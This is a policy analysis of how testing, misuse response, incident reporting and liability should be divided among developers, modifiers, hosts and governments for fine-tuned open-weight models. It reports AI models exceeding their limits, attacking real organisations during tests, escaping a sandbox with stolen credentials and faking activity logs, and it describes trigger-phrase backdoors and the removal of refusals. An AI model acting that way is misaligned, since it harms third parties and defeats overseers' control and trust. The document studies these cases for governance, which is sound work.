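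The researchers didn't see this effect when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself, so a firm couldn't reliably find the problem by checking its data for forbidden subjects.

In another version, the model wrote flawed code and gave the disturbing answers only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. An outside tester who didn't know the phrase could have tested this model at length and found neither problem. The party that chose the training data would have known to include the phrase in its tests.

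Few firms would deliberately train a coding assistant to write unsafe code, but a firm could include flawed code in its training data by accident. A test of programming skill alone wouldn't show how the model answered other questions after that training.

### Who should test the modified version?

The firm that fine-tuned a model usually has the best opportunity to test the result, because any loss of safety is in the new version, not the one the original developer released (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026, *SafeTune*). Some repairs also require the fine-tuning data. For example, Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed copies of 47 of the original model's refusals into the training data. This reduced the increase in harmful Korean answers, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

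Modifiers may have the opportunity to test their models, but Williams and colleagues point out that they may lack the access or information to identify the risks they create. Test results are also hard to interpret. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently, and that automatic judges are unreliable on such answers. They also found that conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe could change with the choice of test or judge.

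A model can give different results from one test to the next. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers tested the same fine-tuned model five times at each stage of its training. Fine-tuning a Mistral model increased both the average toxicity of its answers and the variation between them. A single test could therefore make a modified model look much safer than it is.

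A small firm could still afford to run the same tests on the original and modified versions, repeat them several times, include every language its customers use, and have people read a sample of the answers. The original developer could make this much easier by publishing its test questions and settings along with its scores. It shouldn't publish the most sensitive tests, such as those on biological weapons, so a firm would need help from the developer or a specialist to run those.

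### What the EU code requires

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on when a provider must test again. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter must carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before putting such a model on the market. It must also run lighter tests at suitable points throughout the model's life, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people get access.

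After release, the company must assess the model again if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code gives several examples:

- further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use has materially changed what the model can do;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
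- new evidence casts doubt on the earlier tests.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before making the change available. For its most capable models, it must also normally update its report to the AI Office at least every six months.

These rules work well for a provider's own updates but less well for changes made by another firm. A firm that modifies a model with less than a third of the original compute normally doesn't count as a provider, so the code doesn't require it to test anything. The original provider might have to reassess its model if the modified version became popular enough to change how people used the model, but it would first have to know that version existed. Heron's training compute is also below the threshold for systemic risk, so its maker wouldn't normally have to follow the safety chapter.

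Under the code's transparency chapter, a provider must give companies that build its model into their products documentation that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider should normally answer their requests for further necessary information within 14 days. The standard information includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data.

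Detailed safety results aren't on that list. Providers of models with systemic risk give their evaluation results to the AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An application builder could ask how often a model gives harmful answers in Korean, but the provider might reply that the builder doesn't need that information to understand the model. If the AI Act's exemption for open-source models applies, the provider doesn't have to supply the listed documentation.

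Better documentation would help, but it wouldn't replace a new test, because it can't include test results for a version that didn't exist when the provider wrote it. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure by providers doesn't adequately solve the problem of divided responsibility.

### When a government tests someone else's model

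Government testers can examine a model without building or selling it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to its own users. To check its setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI still benefited from using a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

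To test capability, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards, such as filters, on the closed US models in the comparison. To test safeguards, it used the closed models as the public gets them. It tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as someone might run it on private hardware. This was sensible, because comparing the models' abilities fairly requires different conditions from comparing the products.

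The results depended heavily on the task. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. But it refused none of the 10 tasks from CAISI that involved developing working attacks on software and whose purpose was less openly malicious. Someone who ran only the first test would have thought the safeguards were fairly good.

Z.ai hadn't published its own results on GLM-5.2's safeguards or hacking ability, so CAISI's tests filled a gap. CAISI tested the base model, not versions whose refusals someone had removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It also warns that a company offering GLM-5.2 through its own service might get different results. Firms that modify or sell the model therefore still need to test their versions.

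For Kimi K3, the testing came earlier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights. The two agencies ran only a limited set of tests because of the way the model was hosted. They measured two main abilities:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models, on average |
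|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, for which the model achieved full code execution | 0 | Not stated | 20 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of 10 attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. Early testing could give a developer time to change its plans, but these agencies reported their findings without approving or blocking the release.

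Governments can't test every modified version either, partly because they don't know which versions exist. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. A public record of which base model each product uses would at least help testers decide which products to examine.

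### Who chooses the task, the pass mark and the comparison?

The party that runs a test often also decides what counts as passing. For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose the tasks, defined the High capability threshold, chose o3 as a comparison and decided whether to release the model. It published enough detail for outsiders to criticise these choices, but no one else had to agree to them. Companies that sign the EU code's safety chapter also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify those criteria to the AI Office.

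CAISI has no product to sell, so it has less reason to choose an easy test. But its GLM-5.2 report compares models without setting a pass mark. A bank that wanted to use GLM-5.2 would learn how the model compared with others but would still have to decide whether it was safe enough.

Small differences between test setups can change whether a model passes a fixed limit, so whoever chooses the baseline score can decide the result. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs web code in Chrome. In the joint assessment two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. If a rule allowed each new open model to score at most 10 points more than the previous best, K3 would pass with the 24% baseline, a gain of 8 points, but fail with the 21.4% baseline, a gain of 10.6.

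The modifier or deployer should choose the tests for ordinary use because it knows what the product is for. For severe misuse, an independent body should set the tasks, the pass mark and what the model is compared against, because a company that wants to release a model benefits if any of these is lenient. The developer should still help with the technical setup, since a poorly configured model can look safer than it is.

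### How two small increases can exceed the limit

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmful task with existing tools. A base model raises this to 18%, and a modified version raises it to 25%. Under the rule, a model may add at most 10 percentage points.

The base developer measures a gain of 18 − 10 = 8 points. The modifier compares its version with the base model and measures a gain of 25 − 18 = 7 points. Both pass, although the modified version gives novices 25 − 10 = 15 points more than they had before either company started.

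The modifier could honestly believe that it had used the right comparison, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute's baseline for marginal risk includes existing models, and a base model with public weights is one of them.

There are several ways to close this gap:

| Rule | Base model | Modified version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party measures only its own addition | 8 points: passes | 7 points: passes | Nobody measures the total |
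| Fixed baseline of 10% | 8 points: passes | 15 points: fails | The baseline becomes outdated |
| Cumulative reporting | 8 points: passes | 8 + 7 = 15 points: fails | The two tests must be comparable |
| Absolute ceiling of 20% success | 18%: passes | 25%: fails | Ignores what existing tools can do |
| Base developer must test likely modifications | Fails if its own modified version also reaches 25% | Not released, unless the base developer reduces the risk | The developer may not predict the modification |

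A regulator should update the baseline from time to time to include improvements in unrelated tools, but exclude the base model and other versions of it. A fixed baseline is the simplest option, but it would attribute those improvements to the modified version. Suppose unrelated tools improve until 16% of novices can succeed without either model. The modified version would then add only 9 points, but measured against a fixed baseline of 10%, it would appear to add 15. If the baseline included the base model, that model's release would raise the baseline to 18% and bring back the original problem.

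That exclusion doesn't help when the models are unrelated. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds 6 points to the previous best, the success rate rises from 10% to 40% and no company exceeds the limit. Wallace and colleagues warn about such gradual increases and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. An absolute ceiling would detect the increase, but if existing tools already let 21% of novices succeed, a strict ceiling of 20% would block even a new model that added nothing. It would therefore be better to use the ceiling to trigger an independent review.

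Cumulative reporting shows where the increase came from. The base developer would pass on its results of 10% and 18% with a description of its test, and the modifier would add its own result. The results could be added together only if both companies gave similar people the same task, time and tools. A trial that gave novices a week with the modified version wouldn't be comparable with one that gave them a day with the base model.

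Both rules may seem unfair to the modifier. If the base developer has already used 8 of the 10 points, a modifier that adds just 3 exceeds the limit, even though its change was much smaller. This is reasonable if the purpose is to protect the public, because only the modifier can still prevent the more dangerous version from appearing. A lower limit for base models, such as 5 points, would leave more room for modifiers, but the base model in this example would then fail.

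Testing likely modifications in advance, as OpenAI did, is the only option in the table that could reveal the 15-point total before the base model's release. Developers of capable open-weight models should have to do this, since they can't withdraw the models later. But it can't replace a test of the actual modification, because the developer's own attempt might reach only 19%.

Any of these rules would also need much larger trials than a small firm could afford. These are the approximate 95% confidence intervals for the increases over the 10% baseline, if each group in the trial had the same number of people:

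| People in each group | Base model (measured increase of 8 points) | Modified version (measured increase of 15 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.6 to 17.6 points | 4.7 to 25.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 to 11.0 points | 11.7 to 18.3 points |

With 100 people in each group, the trial couldn't show whether either model exceeded the limit. With 1,000, it would show that the modified version did, but not whether the base model did. A rule therefore has to specify both the limit and how certain a company must be that its model is below it.

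The most practical approach is to combine a dated baseline that excludes related models with cumulative reporting. Anyone who modifies a model would first run cheap automated tests on both the original and their own version. They would need a trial with human participants only if those tests suggested a meaningful increase in dangerous ability. An independent body could run that trial for firms that lack the expertise.

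## Who responds to misuse and reports it

Some people will misuse a model however well companies have tested it, and someone then has to respond. The response has six steps: detect the misuse, confirm it, stop it, repair the weakness behind it, warn others at risk, and report it to the authorities. Who can take each step depends mainly on where the model runs:

| Step | Offered through its maker's interface | Run by another host | Downloaded and run privately |
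|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The maker, from requests and account records | The host; the maker only if someone tells it | Usually the victim, the police or security researchers |
| Confirm | The maker, often with the victim's help | The host, from its logs | Investigators; the maker can help to identify the model |
| Stop | The maker | The host | The police, the victim by blocking the attack, or a company that rents out the hardware |
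| Repair | The maker changes the model or its filters | The host changes its filters; the maker can offer a new version | The victim fixes its own systems; nobody can update the attacker's copy |
| Warn others | The maker | The host and the maker | The victim, the maker and the authorities |
| Report | The maker | The host has the evidence, but any duty under AI law usually falls on the maker | The victim; the maker if it learns of the misuse |

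A company that offers a model only through its own interface has the most options for responding to misuse. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups them into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

In one hypothetical example, a company raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. The change makes automated agents much more practical, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the attackers.

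The exception for emergency services matters because stopping a model can also cause harm. If a host switched off Heron, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, the hospital's medical assistant would stop working too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers agree on possible restrictions with their customers beforehand and plan what customers will use instead. They also warn that companies withdrawing a model may lose business to less cautious rivals.

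A host can use most of the same measures on its own service. But it may find the weakness harder to fix, because it may not know why the model's refusals failed. The maker is more likely to know why but can't see the host's logs. The two companies need a way to share the relevant requests without exposing other customers' data.

### What a developer can do after releasing the weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. That is true of copies that people run privately, but the first developer can still take several useful steps.

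The developer of an open-weight model can ask hosts to remove a version that someone has built for crime, and can help them recognise renamed copies. It can publish a repaired model, which honest hosts and businesses may adopt, but an attacker will keep the old one. If its licence forbids the misuse, the developer can take action against a host or other company that it can identify.

The developer can also help the victims. It can use its own copy of the model to try to reproduce the attack, find out which software flaws the model exploits and warn the makers of that software. This may be its most valuable contribution when the attacker uses private hardware, because it protects the targets without access to the attacker's copy. The developer can also use what it learns to change its next model, or decide not to release that model's weights.

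All of this depends on the developer hearing about the misuse. California's SB 53 helps slightly because it requires every frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact it. But the law doesn't require the developer to answer urgent messages quickly.

### What companies have to report

California, New York and the EU all place their incident-reporting duties on the party that trains the model or puts it on the market:

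| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined in the same way | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
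| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to believe so reasonably | Under the code of practice, learning that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |

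The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers only four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
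- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

This list covers ordinary misuse poorly. A cyberattack that exceeds the threshold for a catastrophic risk (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) still counts only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal personally directed a frontier model through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would probably have nothing to report. It would have to report if the model gave someone expert-level help with a biological weapon and the resulting harm was large enough.

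The 24-hour rule is also narrow, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. A developer that learns of a planned attack on a hospital may therefore have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone. A court might read the rule more broadly, since the legislature asked for a liberal interpretation, but the wording doesn't easily support that reading.

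New York differs from California mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start New York's 72-hour reporting period. Suppose a developer finds strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 6 March. New York's deadline would be 4 March, before the developer was certain. California's 15-day deadline would be 21 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, or 16 March if strong evidence is enough. New York's shorter deadline seems reasonable because both states let developers amend their reports.

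The EU's definition covers more kinds of misuse. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't require 50 victims, and it can include an attack that a person directs.

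The Act itself sets no number of days for models with systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets these deadlines for a company's first report:

| What the incident led to | Deadline under the code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

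A provider that signs the code's safety chapter then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Providers that haven't signed still have to report without undue delay.

None of these duties applies to a company that only hosts someone else's model. In California, a host can report incidents through the same channel as any member of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only the reports that come from developers. Developers are only "encouraged" to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold.

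A report to the state may not warn anyone else, either. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The state can pass them to other government bodies, but the public will see only anonymised totals in an annual report, the first due on 1 January 2027. A second host running the same dangerous version might not learn of the problem in time to act.

### When a host discovers an attack

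Suppose a large company trains an open-weight model called Osprey with 2 × 10^26 operations, offers it in the EU and signs the code's safety chapter. In February 2027, a customer of an American hosting company removes Osprey's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning. The customer then uses the modified model to attack a French company that stores hospital records.

| Day | What happens | Duties under the AI laws |
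|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host's monitoring flags requests that look like hacking | None |
| 2 | The host confirms the attack, saves its logs and closes the account | None; the host acts by choice |
| 3 | The host warns the records company and Osprey's developer | None for the host; the developer's five days under the EU code begin if this is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 5 | The customer resumes the attack with a copy on private hardware | Nobody has a specific duty to stop it |
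| 8 | The attack continues | The developer's first EU report is due |
| 10 | A hospital loses access to its records and a patient dies; the developer finds out that day | The developer has to report the death in the EU; its duties in California and New York are uncertain |
| 13 | Investigators trace the attacker | The EU report on the death is due on the stricter reading; so is New York's report, if the developer has to make one |
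| 25 | The developer finishes its own review | California's report is due, if the developer has to make one |

The most important gap is in the first three days, when the host is the only company that knows about the attack and can stop it. The AI laws don't require the host to do anything. If it closed the account without telling anyone, the developer's deadlines wouldn't start and the records company might not discover the theft for weeks.

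The EU deadline for reporting the death is unclear. Under the code, the developer has ten days from when it learns that its model was involved in the incident. Osprey's developer learned this on day 3, so the deadline could be day 13. If the death counts as a separate incident, the deadline is day 20. A careful developer would include the death in an update as soon as it found out.

In California and New York, the death doesn't clearly make the attack a critical safety incident. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm, and the customer was in control of the model. The best argument for a duty to report is that the death resulted from an "unauthorized" modification to the weights. Most open licences allow modification, but Osprey's might forbid removing safeguards. If so, both states could require a report, and the developer would have only until day 11 to alert a suitable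 authority if other patients were in imminent danger. The definition allows this, though it would be strange for the duty to depend on the wording of a licence.

If the customer had used Heron instead, the patient would still have died, but these AI laws would not have required anyone to report the incident on any date, because Heron's training compute is too low.

Other laws fill part of the gap. Under EU data protection law, the hospitals would normally have 72 hours after learning of the data theft to notify their regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If the host serves customers in the EU, this duty could apply to it because it stores the modified weights for its customer. But these laws weren't written to trace a dangerous model, and the hospitals may not know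 the attacker used one.

### When a model attacks outsiders during a test

The customer in this example chose to attack the records company. In two incidents in July 2026, models attacked real organisations during tests, though nobody had told them to target those organisations. In such cases, responsibility depends more on who set up the test, who controlled the model and who was watching it than on catching a malicious user.

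In one of the incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing companies' models by asking the models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that on 28 July the institute's staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute reviewed 122 test runs and found 10 in which a model had acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

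In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

UK AISI had considerable responsibility for the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, but no longer is. AISI acknowledged that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It also says that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly, which is a sensible standard for anyone who tests dangerous abilities.

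But a safer test environment wouldn't correct the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

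Responsibility for this incident therefore divides fairly clearly between the institute and Anthropic. The institute controlled the internet connection, the monitoring and the power to stop the test. Anthropic had trained the model and was the one that could change its behavior. Switching off the cyber safeguards made the attack easier but doesn't explain why the model went beyond the task.

The reporting rules don't fit this arrangement. SB 53 covers deception only if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring. Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer. Even if it had deceived the institute's staff to avoid their monitoring, SB 53 apparently wouldn't cover it, because the institute isn't the developer. The institute published its first report on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem, but SB 53 wouldn't have required it to.

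### California's case against OpenAI

In the other incident, OpenAI had switched off its own models' cyber safeguards to test how well they could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the internet, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with full access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials.

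Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

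- ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources;
- misled customers and the public about its monitoring and safeguards;
- lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents;
- obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all of them.

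The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

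OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Pusateri said OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office, but the state's account of the investigation conflicts with that claim.

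Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is widespread. In November, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, as well as OpenAI, of violating the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as a model submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. But even if the problem is widespread, that doesn't answer the allegations that OpenAI missed specific warnings and misled the public.

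The responsible company is much easier to identify here than in the UK test. OpenAI trained the models, designed the test and ran the computers, so it could have carried out every step of the response, but the victim still had to detect and stop the attack. The lawsuit also avoids most disputes over who counts as a "developer" or "provider", because the two laws cited on its first page apply to businesses generally.

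SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The law's exception for tests covers only the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, and only if the test was designed to elicit that deception. KQED therefore goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which was designed to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by METR, a research non-profit, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI might have had to report this deception if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in alone probably didn't have to be reported, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

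State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for strengthening SB 53.

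## How the duties could be divided

Most of the laws described so far put their main duties on the company that first trains or releases a model. The usual argument rests on three claims, each partly true: this company knows the model best, its early measures reach every later version, and a few large firms are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones.

### The case for the first developer

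Before release, nobody knows a model better than the company that trained it, but this knowledge goes out of date when other firms improve the model. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it new tools. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. A developer that understands its model thoroughly at release could therefore still underestimate what the model will do a year later.

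There are good reasons to make the developer test likely changes to its model and pass on what it learns. It can try the best-known techniques for changing the model itself, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, and later firms can't reconstruct training data they have never seen. But these reasons don't make Moonshot the right company to test Composer 2, which received about three times as much training from Cursor as from Moonshot.

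Whether the claim about early measures holds depends on the measure. Refusals trained into a model carry over to every copy, but anyone with the weights can easily remove them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot removed the security data from its training. Withholding the weights is the most reliable early measure, and only the first developer can decide to do that.

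The argument about supervision is the most practical of the three. According to Williams and colleagues, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. If inspectors spent one hour on each model, the work would take about 500 people a full year.

The companies that are easiest to supervise may not be the ones creating the risk. A developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company wasn't allowed to use. A developer that has to answer for everything its customers do has a reason to forbid useful modifications or keep customers' chat logs for long periods. Some developers are abroad, and Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object when another country regulates their AI companies.

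None of this makes 900,000 inspections feasible. Williams and colleagues also expect the quality of safety work to fall if too many firms have to do it, because there are too few experts and regulators would have less time for each case. That is a convincing argument against regulating every modifier, but a much weaker one against regulating a few.

### Regulating modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only if it had probably raised the risk to an unacceptable level and if giving it duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. They propose a test to identify such modifiers. The rules must already cover the original model, and the modifier must either have knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards or have another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk.

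Such a reason could be a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute. The paper suggests setting the compute threshold for modifiers very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold for original models. If the rules covered original models above 10^25 operations, the threshold for modifiers would be 10^24.

The table applies the test to four cases, under rules that apply at 10^25 operations and above. Osprey is the large hypothetical model from the previous section.

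| Modification | Does the modifier have duties? |
|---|---|
| A firm deliberately removes Osprey's refusals | Yes |
| A firm weakens Osprey's refusals by accident and doesn't test the result | Probably not, unless it had another reason to expect a serious risk |
| A firm gives Osprey tools that make it much better at hacking | Yes, if the firm has reason to believe the risk could be unacceptable |
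| Cursor turns Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 | Not under this test, because Kimi's estimated compute is below the threshold |

A firm with duties would register with the regulator and describe its changes and plans. It would then have to show either that the changes hadn't made the risk unacceptable or that it had reduced the risk, for instance by adding safeguards.

This test handles the deliberate removal of refusals much better than the EU's one-third rule, because it doesn't depend on the amount of compute used. It handles accidental removal badly, because a firm that never tests its version has little reason to think anything is wrong, and that ignorance could keep it outside the rules. The before-and-after tests recommended earlier would help if every modifier of a covered model had to run them. The Composer 2 result shows another weakness, since a modifier can turn an unregulated model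 into a powerful one. A separate rule for new models, like the EU's, would have to cover that case.

Williams and colleagues don't recommend introducing these duties yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers. Under the guidance, modifiers would choose models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports. The developers would recommend tests and warn modifiers whose changes looked dangerous. Governments would watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate modifiers.

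In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Waiting for evidence makes sense for common, moderate harms, but it is a poor way to learn about catastrophic misuse because the first case could be the disaster that the rules should have prevented.

The paper also looks at aviation and food law. A company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft and not just the new part. Regulators should likewise assess the whole modified model, but they can't build on an earlier certification as aviation authorities do, because nobody has certified Heron. EU food law may be easier to copy. It requires each business to know who supplied a product and who bought it. The maker of an open-weight model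 can't identify everyone who downloads it, but a modifier can at least record which model it started from.

### Controlling modifiers through the developer's terms

A law could instead make the first developer control those who modify its model. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can check who its customers are, look for dangerous training data, limit the amount of fine-tuning and cut off access. The regulator would then need to supervise only the developer. But if the developer did nothing, the regulator might have no power over the modifier. A developer could also use safety as an excuse to shut out a competitor.

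The EU's rules already encourage this kind of control. When a modifier stays below the one-third line, the Commission doesn't specify who is responsible for the changed model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, suggests that the duties stay with the original provider unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the AI Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider what it has changed. Orrick therefore advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on modification into their contracts, and to make modifiers pay for any fines they cause.

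These terms suit paying customers better than people who download free weights. A provider that imposes them could also lose the AI Act's partial exemption for open-source models, although the Commission accepts specific safety terms that reasonably restrict dangerous uses. A duty to report every modification to the provider would probably be excessive.

### The party that can reduce the risk most cheaply

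Another approach is to give each duty to the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. Suppose people's misuse of Heron's medical version would cause €1 million in expected harm a year, and three companies could each do something about it:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the remaining harm it prevents | Harm prevented, if the companies act in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medical firm restores the refusals and retests | €15,000 | 60% | €600,000 |
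| The host filters requests | €40,000 | 50% | €200,000 |
| Heron's maker makes the refusals harder to remove | €900,000 | 20% | €40,000 |

The medical firm should clearly act. So should the host, because its filter prevents five times as much harm as it costs. The €900,000 measure available to Heron's maker seems too expensive for one version of Heron, but if there are 1,000 similar versions, it would prevent €40 million in harm across them. The best choice therefore depends on whether the law requires companies to count the harm prevented in one version or in all of them, and often more than one company should act.

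In practice, nobody has such precise figures in advance. If a court decided afterwards who could have acted most cheaply, companies wouldn't know their duties until someone had been hurt. A legislature could avoid this by assigning each task beforehand, based on typical costs. Reed and colleagues propose something similar for autonomous AI. They would divide responsibility according to each party's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and ability to prevent harm, but the regulated business that uses the AI would remain mainly responsible.

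### A lead party or a whole company

Naming a lead party gives the regulator one company to contact, even if others do much of the work. For consortia, the EU usually treats the coordinator as the provider. UK financial regulation develops this approach further. According to Reed and colleagues, a financial firm that outsources a service must ensure that its supplier reports serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers.

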